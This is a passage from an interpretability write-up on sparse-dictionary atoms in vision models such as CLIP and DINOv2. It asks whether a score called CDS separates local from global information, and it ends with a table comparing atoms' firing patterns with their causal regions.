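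The best evidence for global content comes from CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels. Removing the low-CDS atoms raised its ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the high-CDS atoms and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct are together enough to identify the category. But the two groups of atoms are least distinct in this model, because its low-CDS atoms are more active on outlier tokens than on ordinary ones.

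The supplement to *Beyond Semantics* repeats the analysis on other models and finds the same general pattern. In DINOv2-B, attention to outlier tokens moved by 7.0 patches, compared with 0.6 for other tokens. Removing the low-CDS atoms lowered segmentation from 25.3 to 15.5, while removing the high-CDS atoms raised it to 26.1. Registers largely eliminate outlier tokens, so if the score mainly detects outliers, a DINOv2 with registers should have far fewer high-CDS atoms. It would still have Elsewhere atoms, which depend on distant content in a way the score doesn't capture.

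CDS is therefore a good way to find atoms whose maps are unstable, and such maps are weak evidence of what an atom stands for. CDS separates local from global information only to the extent that global information is held in outlier tokens. One could test this separation directly by applying RISE to a sample of atoms from each group and comparing the sizes of their causal regions.

### Firing pattern and causal region together

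An atom's firing pattern and its causal region can each be compact or spread out, and all four combinations occur. The examples below come from Han and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Fel and colleagues. Of these, the usual reading of the map works only for the face atom. Many register-only atoms, such as those for lighting style, probably belong with the "Green Image" atom, but nobody has yet measured their causal regions. The table omits atoms that respond only to grid position, because no part of the image drives them.

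| | Compact causal region | Spread-out causal region |
|---|---|---|
| **Compact firing** | "Human face" in CLIP: fires on the face, which appears to be what drives it | "Green Image" in CLIP: fires on the class token and depends on green areas across the scene |
| **Spread-out firing** | Elsewhere atom in DINOv2: fires around a rabbit and depends on the rabbit | "Three" in CLIP: fires on scattered patches and depends on three separate objects |
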